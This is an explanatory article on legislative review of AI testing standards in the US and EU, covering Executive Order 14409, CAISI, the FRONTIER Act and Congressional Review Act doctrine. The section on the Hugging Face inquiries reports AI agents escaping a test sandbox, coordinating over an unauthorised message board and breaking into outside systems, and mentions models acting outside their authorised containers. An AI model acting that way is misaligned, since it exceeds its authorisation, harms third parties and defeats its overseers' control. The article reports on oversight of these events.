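# Legislative review and override of AI evaluation and testing standards

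## Who writes AI testing standards and what a legislature can do about them

Legislative review of AI testing standards is a legislature's use of its powers over safety-testing requirements that someone else has written. The writer is usually a government agency, but can also be a standards body, a government-licensed private auditor, or the company that built the model. Legislatures delegate this work because it is technical and goes out of date quickly, and they usually keep some power to inspect, delay or cancel the result. Few binding testing standards exist yet for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws often identify by the computing power used to train them. Much of the American evidence therefore comes from bills and from safety rules for other products.

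### From a test to a standard

An evaluation is a structured trial of what a model can do, what risks it poses or how well its safeguards hold. For example, to test whether a model can help carry out a cyberattack, evaluators build a practice computer network with known weaknesses, give the model a goal such as reading a protected file, and let it issue commands up to a fixed limit of time or money. They repeat the trial and count the successes. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so developers often give government evaluators versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*.

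A method like this becomes a testing standard only when a text also settles who must run the test, on which models, and what result they have to reach. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, partly meets this definition. Section 3(a), printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal departments 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order provides for a test and officials to run it, but developers choose whether to submit a model, and a score above the threshold doesn't oblige them to do anything.

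### Who writes the standards, and whom they bind

The U.S. agency most closely involved in AI testing standards is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before release, and it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Developers take part voluntarily, and the office's output is not binding. The office also had no permanent basis in law, which leaves an administration fairly free to reshape it. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News'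 *AP sources* (2026). Most documents about the office predate the change and call it CAISI.

The European Union has gone further. Its AI Act, now in force, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's AI Office supervises those providers. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the Office's support. A provider that doesn't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirement and show in another way that it complies.

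Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publish standards that companies adopt voluntarily. A standard gains legal effect when a law or rule refers to it. In the EU, it can also gain legal effect as a harmonised standard, which is written at the European Commission's request. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law.

Licensed auditors for frontier models are still a proposal at the federal level. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would create independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by the government to assess how a developer manages risk. The private body would write the test, because an applicant for a licence would submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it meant to use. The government would judge whether the plan was adequate. Unless the bill passes, no developer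 has to undergo such an assessment.

Developers also write their own standards. The companies in the White House's voluntary AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company can rewrite these standards at any time unless a law prevents it. California's frontier-AI law, for example, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

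### The federal position in late 2026

Federal testing of frontier models is voluntary. Under section 3(b) of the June order, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a covered frontier model. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the two sides can choose together. Press accounts tend not to distinguish this limited release from the public release, which could come much later. For example, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes companies sharing models before they reach the public.

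Section 3(c) of the order includes a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limits what officials can do under the order, but Congress could still create such a requirement by statute.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a test of hacking capabilities. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026), so a congressional committee would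 have to obtain it before judging the test.

A voluntary framework may not be optional in practice. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal commentary, suggested in June that participation could become close to mandatory, since a developer that stayed out would risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. If this prediction, made before the framework existed, proves right, a legislature's job will be harder because the pressure to participate won't come from a rule it can cancel.

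As far as the public record shows, no binding federal testing standard for frontier models existed by early December 2026, though a classified directive or a term in a government contract could exist out of view. On 17 November Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, was still calling for mandatory reviews to go beyond the voluntary scheme, MeriTalk reported. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states on 2 December as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and favoured existing regulators and "industry-led standards", according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

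The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would change this. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill sets three tiers of developer (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer has also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large one, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model. Large ones would also need a risk framework and a yearly audit, and very large ones would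 have to hire an IVO as well. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would make the rules. The bill had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). In September, Obernolte was hoping for a November hearing and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, but its full text was still unreleased ten days later (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

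### Why legislatures delegate

Delegation is a legislature's grant to another body of the power to make rules or decisions. The FRONTIER Act would delegate twice. Congress would define catastrophic risk, roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes, in one incident of certain kinds (such as an unsupervised cyberattack), to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The Under Secretary would then have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' risk frameworks and write the licensing rules for IVOs. The IVO would propose the actual benchmarks, so the choice of test for a very large developer's model, such as a trial on a practice network, would be two steps removed from elected members.

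The criterion that Congress would set is also loose. An IVO would assess whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the U.S. House of Representatives text defines as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a model with a given cyberattack score meets that criterion. Much of the policy would therefore be made in the lower layers, which is the main reason a legislature might want to review them.

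The first argument for delegating is speed. Under the bill, the Under Secretary would review the framework rules at least once a year, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Congress does not amend statutes that often. Eleven bills from the same AI package cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September; Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process", Saxena reported.

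Expertise and secrecy are also reasons to delegate. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argued that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The same could be said of most legislative committees, and a public debate over the details of a good attack test would help attackers. Delegation also lets members take credit for acting on a danger while an agency takes the blame for the awkward choices, a less flattering motive that political scientists have long pointed out in other fields.

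A legislature can also let an official narrow a law's coverage without letting them widen it. The bill would allow the Under Secretary to raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by regulation, but it gives no power to lower them. The Under Secretary could therefore release developers from the law as training runs grow, but covering smaller developers would take another Act of Congress.

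### What a legislature can do afterwards

After a legislature delegates the writing of standards, it can examine, delay or overturn them. It can also reserve a power over future standards in the delegating law.

A legislature can examine a standard through hearings, demands for documents or a commissioned study to find out what it contains and how well it works. The FRONTIER Act would provide some information for this through yearly reports to Congress on safety incidents and, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a yearly report on the IVO market from the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. Examination has no legal effect of its own, but it works on voluntary standards, to which the stronger powers barely apply.

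Delay means postponing the date a standard takes effect or the date an agency starts enforcing it. Sometimes the delay is written into the delegating law. For instance, a regulation raising the FRONTIER Act's thresholds could not take effect until 180 days after publication, which would give Congress time to react. The downside of a delay depends on what applies in the meantime. Developers keep using an older test if one stays in force, and otherwise release models without one.

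Overturning a standard removes its legal force. Congress can always do this by passing a new statute, and the Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a faster procedure for agency rules. Some foreign parliaments can annul a delegated rule by a vote alone. A vote to overturn the August framework would achieve very little, though, because the framework imposes no duty on developers that Congress could lift. To stop the tests, Congress would have to forbid officials to run them or refuse to fund them.

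The reserved powers include an expiry date, a compulsory waiting period, and a requirement that the legislature approve a rule before it takes effect. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a discussion draft that contained an expiry date. The 269-page draft, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have had CAISI oversee developers and would have ended the transparency and audit requirements after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The summary of the July bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no expiry date for those requirements and no vote of Congress on the Under Secretary's rules. It does include time limits of 45 and 90 days on the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders restricting a dangerous model.

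### The default

All of these arrangements depend on the default, meaning what happens to a standard if the legislature does nothing. Suppose an agency issues a binding cyberattack test, the House votes against it by 230 to 205, and the Senate never votes. Developers must run the test if the law lets a rule stand unless Congress rejects it, but not if the law contains an approval requirement, under which a rule has no effect until Congress votes for it. With an expiry date, the test would stop applying after a few years without anyone deciding that it should. Since legislatures never vote on most of the rules that agencies make, the default will often determine whether a standard applies.

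A law can also specify what happens if an agency misses a deadline. Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing a model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, MeriTalk reported. This protects companies from an open-ended wait, but if the NSA had too few evaluators, a model could be released before its mandatory review was finished.

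## Deciding whether a federal standard is open to review

An ordinary bill to overturn a testing standard usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Under the Congressional Review Act (CRA), a simple Senate majority is enough to cancel an agency rule, provided the House agrees and the President signs. But the Act covers only "rules", and it is often unclear whether a document about AI testing is one.

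### What counts as a rule

The CRA takes its definition from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. A rule is an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect" whose purpose is to implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, or to describe how the agency is organised and does its work. The U.S. Code's *§ 804. Definitions* then excludes three kinds of rule from the CRA:

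- rules of particular applicability, such as the approval of one company's merger;
- rules relating to agency management or personnel;
- rules about an agency's organisation, procedure or practice, unless they substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, interprets these exclusions in legal opinions. It treats a rule as particular when an agency addresses it to an identified party and considers that party's circumstances. By that test, a rule for every "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act would still be general, even if only three companies met the threshold.

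The procedural exclusion is harder to apply. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), an opinion about AI export controls, describes some earlier cases. In 2018, GAO applied the exclusion to a Social Security manual on how staff should use information from the internet when deciding benefit claims, because the manual bound only the staff. It did not apply the exclusion to Federal Reserve letters about what supervisors expected of banks, because those letters affected how banks ran themselves. A CAISI instruction on how often its own evaluators should repeat a cyberattack trial would resemble the manual. A CAISI letter telling developers which safeguards it expects to find would be closer to the Federal Reserve letters, although CAISI has no supervisory power over the companies it tests.

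The APA's definition of a rule excludes orders, which are an agency's final decisions in particular matters and can include the grant of a licence. The CRA also applies only to final agency action and doesn't cover actions of the President, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act*. Congress therefore can't use it against Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI testing. It might be able to use it against an agency document that carries out the order, because GAO looks at whether the agency was exercising its own statutory authority, even if the President started the process.

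### Guidance and "major" rules

The CRA can apply to a document even if the agency doesn't call it a regulation or ask for public comment on it. In May 2018 Congress cancelled a March 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans. This was the first time it had used the Act on guidance that an agency had neither put out for comment nor submitted. Some guidance still falls outside the Act. GAO's *U.S. Department of State, Bureau of Educational and Cultural Affairs* (2025) concluded that a "guidance directive" did not meet the APA definition.

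A rule is "major" if the head of the White House's regulatory review office finds that it is likely to have an annual economic effect of at least $100 million, cause a major increase in costs or prices, or significantly harm competition, employment, innovation or similar interests. A major rule normally can't take effect for 60 days, and GAO has to report to Congress on whether the agency followed the required procedure. Congress can cancel a rule whether or not it is major, although GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* begins by describing a review of "major" rules, which can give the impression that only those can be canceled. A regulation requiring costly AI audits could well be major, since opponents would argue that it harmed innovation even if the direct costs were below $100 million.

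### When an agency doesn't submit the document

An agency must send each rule to both chambers and to GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can use the fast procedure for cancelling a rule only after it receives the rule. If an agency decides that its document isn't a rule and doesn't send it, Congress can't start that procedure. A court is unlikely to order the agency to submit the document, because section 805 of the CRA bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under the Act, and most courts have read this as covering a failure to submit.

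Congress has developed a way around the problem. A member asks GAO whether the document is a rule, and GAO asks the agency for its legal views before giving an opinion. If GAO concludes that the agency should have submitted the document, a senator can have the opinion printed in the Congressional Record, and the Senate treats its publication as starting the fast-track procedure. None of this is in the text of the CRA. The parliamentarians, who advise each chamber on its procedure, determine whether a resolution qualifies for the fast track and have generally deferred to GAO.

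Agencies do not reliably observe the 60-day wait even for rules they do submit. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026), published in April, examined all 462 major rules that agencies issued and submitted from 21 January 2021 to 20 January 2025. For 119 of them (26%), the agency set too early an effective date and claimed no exception. Agencies claimed an exception for another 82, in 70 cases by finding "good cause" to skip public notice and comment. The remaining 261, a little over half, had the full wait. Of the 119 rules, 19 missed the 60 days by less than five days, but 43 gave Congress less than 30 days, and in some cases Congress received the rule after its stated effective date.

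Part of the trouble is clerical, since both chambers require paper copies and agencies can't predict when a copy will count as received. The House uses the date its parliamentarian's staff stamp the document, while the Senate uses the date a notice of receipt appears in the Congressional Record. GAO recommended that Congress define receipt in the Act. The study counted only rules that reached GAO, so it can't show how many documents agencies never send. It did find three rules that the Agriculture Department initially didn't submit because it didn't consider them rules.

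### GAO's opinions on AI and NIST documents

GAO's May 2026 opinion on AI export controls shows how broadly the definition of a rule can apply. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights (the numerical parameters) of the most advanced models. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the press release was a rule.

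GAO found that Commerce's plan to rescind the AI Diffusion Rule wasn't final, because that still required a rulemaking, but that its decision not to enforce the rule was final and applied to everyone the rule covered. Commerce argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO answered that the department was acting as though the rule no longer existed, and cited Commerce's claim that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market. GAO distinguished a 2024 case in which the Education Department postponed penalties for late student-loan payments, because borrowers still owed the money and interest kept accruing. If GAO follows the same reasoning again, a press release suspending a binding AI test would be a rule, and Congress could vote to cancel the suspension.

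GAO took almost six months to answer Warren, and the press release was a year old when it did. She had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, six days after GAO issued it.

The nearest precedent for a CAISI guideline concerns patents. In December 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce agency in which CAISI began, published a draft framework on when the government should force the owner of a federally funded invention to license it to others. GAO's *National Institute of Standards and Technology, Department of Commerce* (2024) concluded that the draft was not a rule because NIST was still working through more than 52,000 comments and might change the text significantly. GAO took no position on NIST's argument that the final version would also be exempt. Documents are not exempt from review simply because NIST issues them. NIST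 has also submitted a binding regulation on the use of semiconductor subsidies, which GAO reviewed as a major rule in its *Department of Commerce, National Institute of Standards and Technology*.

### Six AI documents

The table applies these tests to six documents that exist now or would exist under the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill. Where an answer is marked "inference", there is no ruling on the document itself, and the answer follows from the statutory definition and GAO's decisions on comparable documents.

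| Document | Is it likely to be a rule? | Reason | Status of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary CAISI test guideline | Draft: no. Final version: uncertain | A draft isn't final. A final guideline applies generally, but may describe a technique without prescribing policy | Draft: inference from GAO's decision on NIST's draft. Final version: inference, with no close precedent |
| Regulation on minimum requirements for IVO assessments | Yes | It would bind all IVOs in future | Inference |
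| Licence of one IVO | No | The APA treats licensing as an order | Inference from the APA's text |
| Emergency order against one model | No | It would decide one developer's case on the facts about one model | Inference |
| Testing agreement with one company | No | It settles terms with one named party | Inference |
| Developer's own safety framework | No | A company isn't a federal agency | Inference from the APA's text |

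The final CAISI guideline is the hardest case. It would come from an agency, apply to developers in general and concern future conduct, but it is unclear whether advice that nobody has to follow "prescribes" policy. GAO has found that statements encouraging regulated companies to change their practices can substantially affect those companies, but CAISI doesn't regulate the developers who might read its guideline. The case for calling the guideline a rule would be stronger if it set out what risk the government considers acceptable. If another agency required contractors to follow the guideline, that requirement could itself be a rule.

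The emergency order is easier to classify because GAO has decided a similar case. In *U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), GAO held that a finding that eight named areas had missed an air-quality deadline was an order, and that even if it were a rule, it would be one of particular applicability. A testing agreement could be harder to classify if CAISI published standard terms for every developer. GAO made a similar distinction in 2024, when it treated a Commerce notice inviting grant applications as a final action, separate from the later decisions on individual applicants, because the notice set the criteria for all of them.

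The White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 doesn't clearly belong in any row. If it is a presidential document, the CRA doesn't apply. If a department issued it under its own statutory powers, the department would face the same question as CAISI does with its final guideline.

### The California waivers

In 2025 Congress used the CRA on documents that GAO had twice said were not rules. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. Only California can obtain a waiver, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant unless it makes one of three findings, such as that California's decision was arbitrary. Under President Biden, EPA announced a waiver for trucks in April 2023 and two more in January 2025, one for new cars and one for nitrogen-oxide emissions from heavy vehicles. EPA stated in each notice that the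 CRA did not apply. In November 2023, GAO had taken the same view of an earlier California waiver.

On 19 February 2025, under President Trump, EPA submitted all three notices to Congress as rules without explaining why it had changed its position. Three Democratic senators asked GAO for an opinion. GAO doesn't normally give one on a document that an agency has already submitted, so it offered its "views" in a letter, *Observations Regarding the Environmental Protection Agency's Submission of Notices of Decision* (2025). GAO argued that a waiver was an order because EPA had considered one state's request on its particular facts and granted a form of permission. GAO added that even if a waiver were a rule, it would be one of particular applicability, which the CRA excludes.

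The Senate parliamentarian relied on GAO's letter when advising that the CRA did not apply (Hart-Curran, *The Congressional Review Act in 2025*, 2026). Congress passed the three resolutions anyway. The House approved them on 30 April and 1 May, the Senate passed the one on new cars on 22 May, and Trump signed all three on 12 June.

Supporters of the disapprovals made both procedural and substantive arguments. On procedure, the White House budget office argued in OMB's *CA Waiver Letter to GAO* (2025) that the Act gives GAO no power to decide what a rule is, and that EPA's submission was all Congress needed. It added that EPA had previously submitted an action revoking a Clean Air Act preemption provision, and that GAO's own website still listed that action as a final rule. The chairmen of two House committees opened a review of GAO for publishing its letter, according to *Comer, Guthrie Review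 GAO's Intervention in CRA Process*, from Representative Comer's office. On substance, Buschbacher and Conde maintained in *More Thoughts on Why the Congressional Review Act Applies to EPA "Waivers"* that the waivers were open to review. A waiver's effects do somewhat resemble a rule's, because although EPA grants it to one state, it determines for years what every manufacturer selling vehicles there must do.

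Opponents relied mainly on the text and the precedent. Legal Planet's *Congress Lacks the Power to Overturn California's Car Waiver* (2025) warned that a later Congress could use the same method on waivers that benefit Republican states. Richard Revesz, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under Biden, argued in The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* that Congress had violated its own law and weakened the filibuster. Brugger (2026) reported in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* that Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, expected similar cases to be "very, very rare".

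GAO has the better reading of the statute. The APA's definition of a licence includes an agency's approval or permission, which fairly describes a waiver, and the CRA's exclusion for rules of particular applicability would have little effect if wide economic effects were enough to make a decision general. But OMB was right that GAO's view is not binding. California and other states sued, arguing that Congress had in substance disapproved a state's rules, and the case was still pending in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service reports that in September one trial court held that it could review an agency's decision to classify an action as a rule under the APA, but not the decision to submit that rule to Congress. If other courts agree, challengers may have a way to contest the classification, though section 805 would still bar review of the submission.

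### Technical documents that nobody wrote as rules

The waivers were part of a wider change. According to The Regulatory Review's *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025*, nine of the 22 disapprovals signed that year concerned documents that agencies had not originally submitted. Three were the waivers, and the other six were Bureau of Land Management decisions on public land, including four resource management plans. The Interior Department had never treated such plans as rules, but GAO decided that they were. The oldest of the six decisions dated from April 2022, and Revesz saw no logical limit on how far back Congress could go, other than the CRA's enactment in 1996.

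A CAISI guideline could likewise come up for disapproval years after publication. A member could ask GAO for an opinion, or a new administration could submit its predecessor's guideline as a rule and ask Congress to disapprove it. The second method could work even for documents marked "no" in the table, such as an IVO's licence, if a Senate majority were again willing to disregard the parliamentarian. Either way, disapproval needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so the most likely targets are documents left by a previous administration of the other party.

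Congress would also have to identify the right document. GAO pointed out that two of the three California notices only announced waivers that EPA had granted in separate decision documents. EPA had not submitted those documents, so it was unclear whether disapproving the notices would affect the waivers. An AI test may be spread across a published guideline, a set of unpublished tasks and the software that scores the answers. Cancelling the guideline might leave evaluators free to keep using the tasks and software.

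An agency can reduce the risk by submitting a final guideline to Congress when it publishes it. That would start the limited period for fast-track disapproval immediately, rather than leaving a later Congress to start it. But the agency would be conceding that its technical advice is a rule.

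## Examining and postponing a standard

Congressional committees can examine any testing standard, including the voluntary guidelines and company frameworks that the Congressional Review Act may not cover. But if a committee finds a fault that will take time to fix, Congress has to pass a law to postpone the standard, unless the original law already provides for a delay.

### What a committee can ask for

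At a hearing, legislators question officials, developers and outside evaluators, usually in public. This helps get reasons on the record, such as why an agency treats three successful cyberattacks in ten attempts as dangerous. Hearings are a poor way to examine technical detail, partly because each legislator typically gets only a few minutes to ask questions.

A committee can request documents that show how a test was run. For a cyberattack test, it could ask for the written procedure, the results, and the logs of every command the model issued. Its staff could then check whether evaluators ended trials early or left the model's safeguards on, either of which would make the model look less capable than it is. But a request isn't binding, so the recipient can answer in part or not at all.

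A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and a committee can issue one to a private developer as well as an agency. Many House committee chairs can issue subpoenas alone, while Senate committees often need a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. If the recipient refuses to comply, the chamber can hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, or ask a court to enforce the order. Either process can take so long that newer models have replaced the frontier model in question.

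A committee can also ask GAO for a study. GAO has a legal right to most agency records, so it could check whether government evaluators followed their guideline. It has no general right to a developer's files. A study usually takes months, so it is better suited to examining whether an agency has enough skilled evaluators than to examining a model due for release next week.

Finally, Congress can write a reporting requirement into law so that it receives information without having to ask. Agencies sometimes send these reports late, but Congress can attach consequences. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill contained many reporting requirements and limited officials' travel until they met set objectives.

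### The Hugging Face inquiries

Congress's inquiries into one failed test in 2026 illustrate what these tools produce. In July, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing code. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. They found that more than 1,200 AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

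On 10 August, 29 House members led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, sent OpenAI questions with a 24 August deadline. House Democrats also asked Speaker Mike Johnson for hearings at which AI chief executives would testify under oath. In *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, Stanciuc (2026) stresses that the Democrats, as the minority, couldn't call a hearing or issue a subpoena themselves.

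Casar concluded from OpenAI's partial reply that there had been significant security errors by the company and in the third-party software it relied on, including improper sandboxing (sandboxing isolates a program from other systems). This matters for testing standards because tests of dangerous capabilities need a secure place to run. Casar also told OpenAI that it had "failed to release the logs", according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). But Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that the company had provided some of the requested logs on 31 August. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI gave members logs that it didn't publish, since Casar's letter also complained about the lack of "public release".

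Anthropic, which had received a similar letter about its own security incidents, also left gaps in its answer. According to Casar, it didn't say how many times in the past year a model used inside the company had acted outside its authorised container. Legislators would need that number to judge whether companies' containment rules work.

The Senate inquiry had more formal weight because Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired the subcommittee that ran it. On 9 September he sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers and documents by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He asked about every time the company's agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, and accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue after it knew the agents were misbehaving. METR's assessment doesn't settle that charge because, as MeriTalk noted,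 it mainly covered 7 to 13 July and didn't determine when OpenAI became aware of the unauthorised behaviour. The company's internal records would therefore be more useful than another outside review of the same week.

A day after Hawley's letter, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies enough information to assess its models. OpenAI referred both senators to the detailed report it had already published, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

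Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before the documents were due. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. If he is right, a testing standard that assumes a person will watch each run would be hard to follow. According to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, several senators supported Painter's call for more public information on capabilities, safeguards and incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

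Other investigators could use compulsory powers sooner. CNA's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced on 1 October that he had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI. As an executive official, he didn't need a legislative majority to do so.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress and will take control of the committees in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expected Democratic oversight to cover how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The new chairs could then repeat the August requests, backed by subpoenas. In December it was still unclear which committees would lead, and some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special AI panel because it could take over part of their work.

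### What the FRONTIER Act would send to Congress

Mandatory reports would make Congress less dependent on who chairs a committee. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House, has five main reporting duties, three of which concern the Secretary of Commerce's emergency orders against dangerous models.

| Report | Deadline | Recipients | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of an emergency order or renewal | Within 3 days | Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and both Judiciary committees | A copy of the order, the reasons for it and any technical assessment |
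| Notice that an order has ended or a court has limited it | Within 7 days | The same four committees | What happened and why |
| Report on the emergency powers | At least every six months | The same four committees | Orders, hearings and court cases, plus changes to published methods for judging risk |
| GAO report on the verification market | Yearly, starting within a year of enactment | House Energy and Commerce, Senate Commerce | The number and capacity of licensed IVOs, and their independence from industry |
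| Report on critical safety incidents | Yearly, starting by 1 January 2028 | Congress and the President | Anonymised, combined information about incidents |

The three-day notice would matter most at the beginning of an emergency. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a full technical assessment, and in urgent cases without warning the developer. The bill requires publication of final orders but not provisional ones. Courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. For up to 45 days, the notice to the four committees might be the only regular outside check.

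Congress would have only a weak check on the Secretary's orders, because the bill gives it notice of an order but no special power to cancel it. A committee could question the Secretary or press for a change. To lift an order against the Secretary's wishes, Congress would have to pass an ordinary statute, and a provisional order would probably lapse before then. A final order lasts 90 days and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, so Congress would have more time to act if the Secretary kept renewing it.

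The six-monthly report is closer to a review of testing standards, since it would list changes to the Secretary's published methods for judging imminent risk. But the Secretary doesn't have to publish any methods, and could apply a new one to a model months before the report arrived. Committees might learn more from a final order. If the Secretary has published methods, the order must come with an assessment applying them to the particular model, and staff could check whether the result supports the restriction.

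GAO's first report might come too early to be very informative. Very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary had written the licensing rules and issued the first suitable licence. The report would be due one year after enactment, so it could describe a market in which nobody had yet completed an assessment. It could still be useful if it showed that few organisations were applying for licences, or that most applicants depended on AI companies for money.

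Congress would learn less from the incident report than Casar and Hawley asked for. Developers would have to inform the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred, but Congress would receive only anonymised, combined information, possibly a year later. An escape like the one in July would probably count as a loss of control. Members couldn't tell from the yearly report which company's test environment had failed, so they would still need to request or subpoena the details.

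The choice of recipients could also cause trouble, because the four committees don't include Hawley's parent committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, or the House Science Committee, one of the two committees considering the bill. These clauses may change before a vote. Lau and colleagues cited a Politico report that Rep. Lori Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting.

### What committees may not see

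A committee that obtains an audit may find the useful parts redacted. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would publish each IVO's assessment report but could redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal information. They would have to explain the character of each redaction. The Under Secretary could see the full report and decide whether a redaction was too broad. Federal and participating state attorneys general could ask for that decision, but the bill gives congressional committees no right to do so.

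A committee could still ask the Commerce Department for the full version. The bill would exempt assessment reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, but that Act doesn't authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. The department might resist anyway. The bill would restrict incident reports to "personnel with a specific need to know", and officials could argue that this excludes congressional staff.

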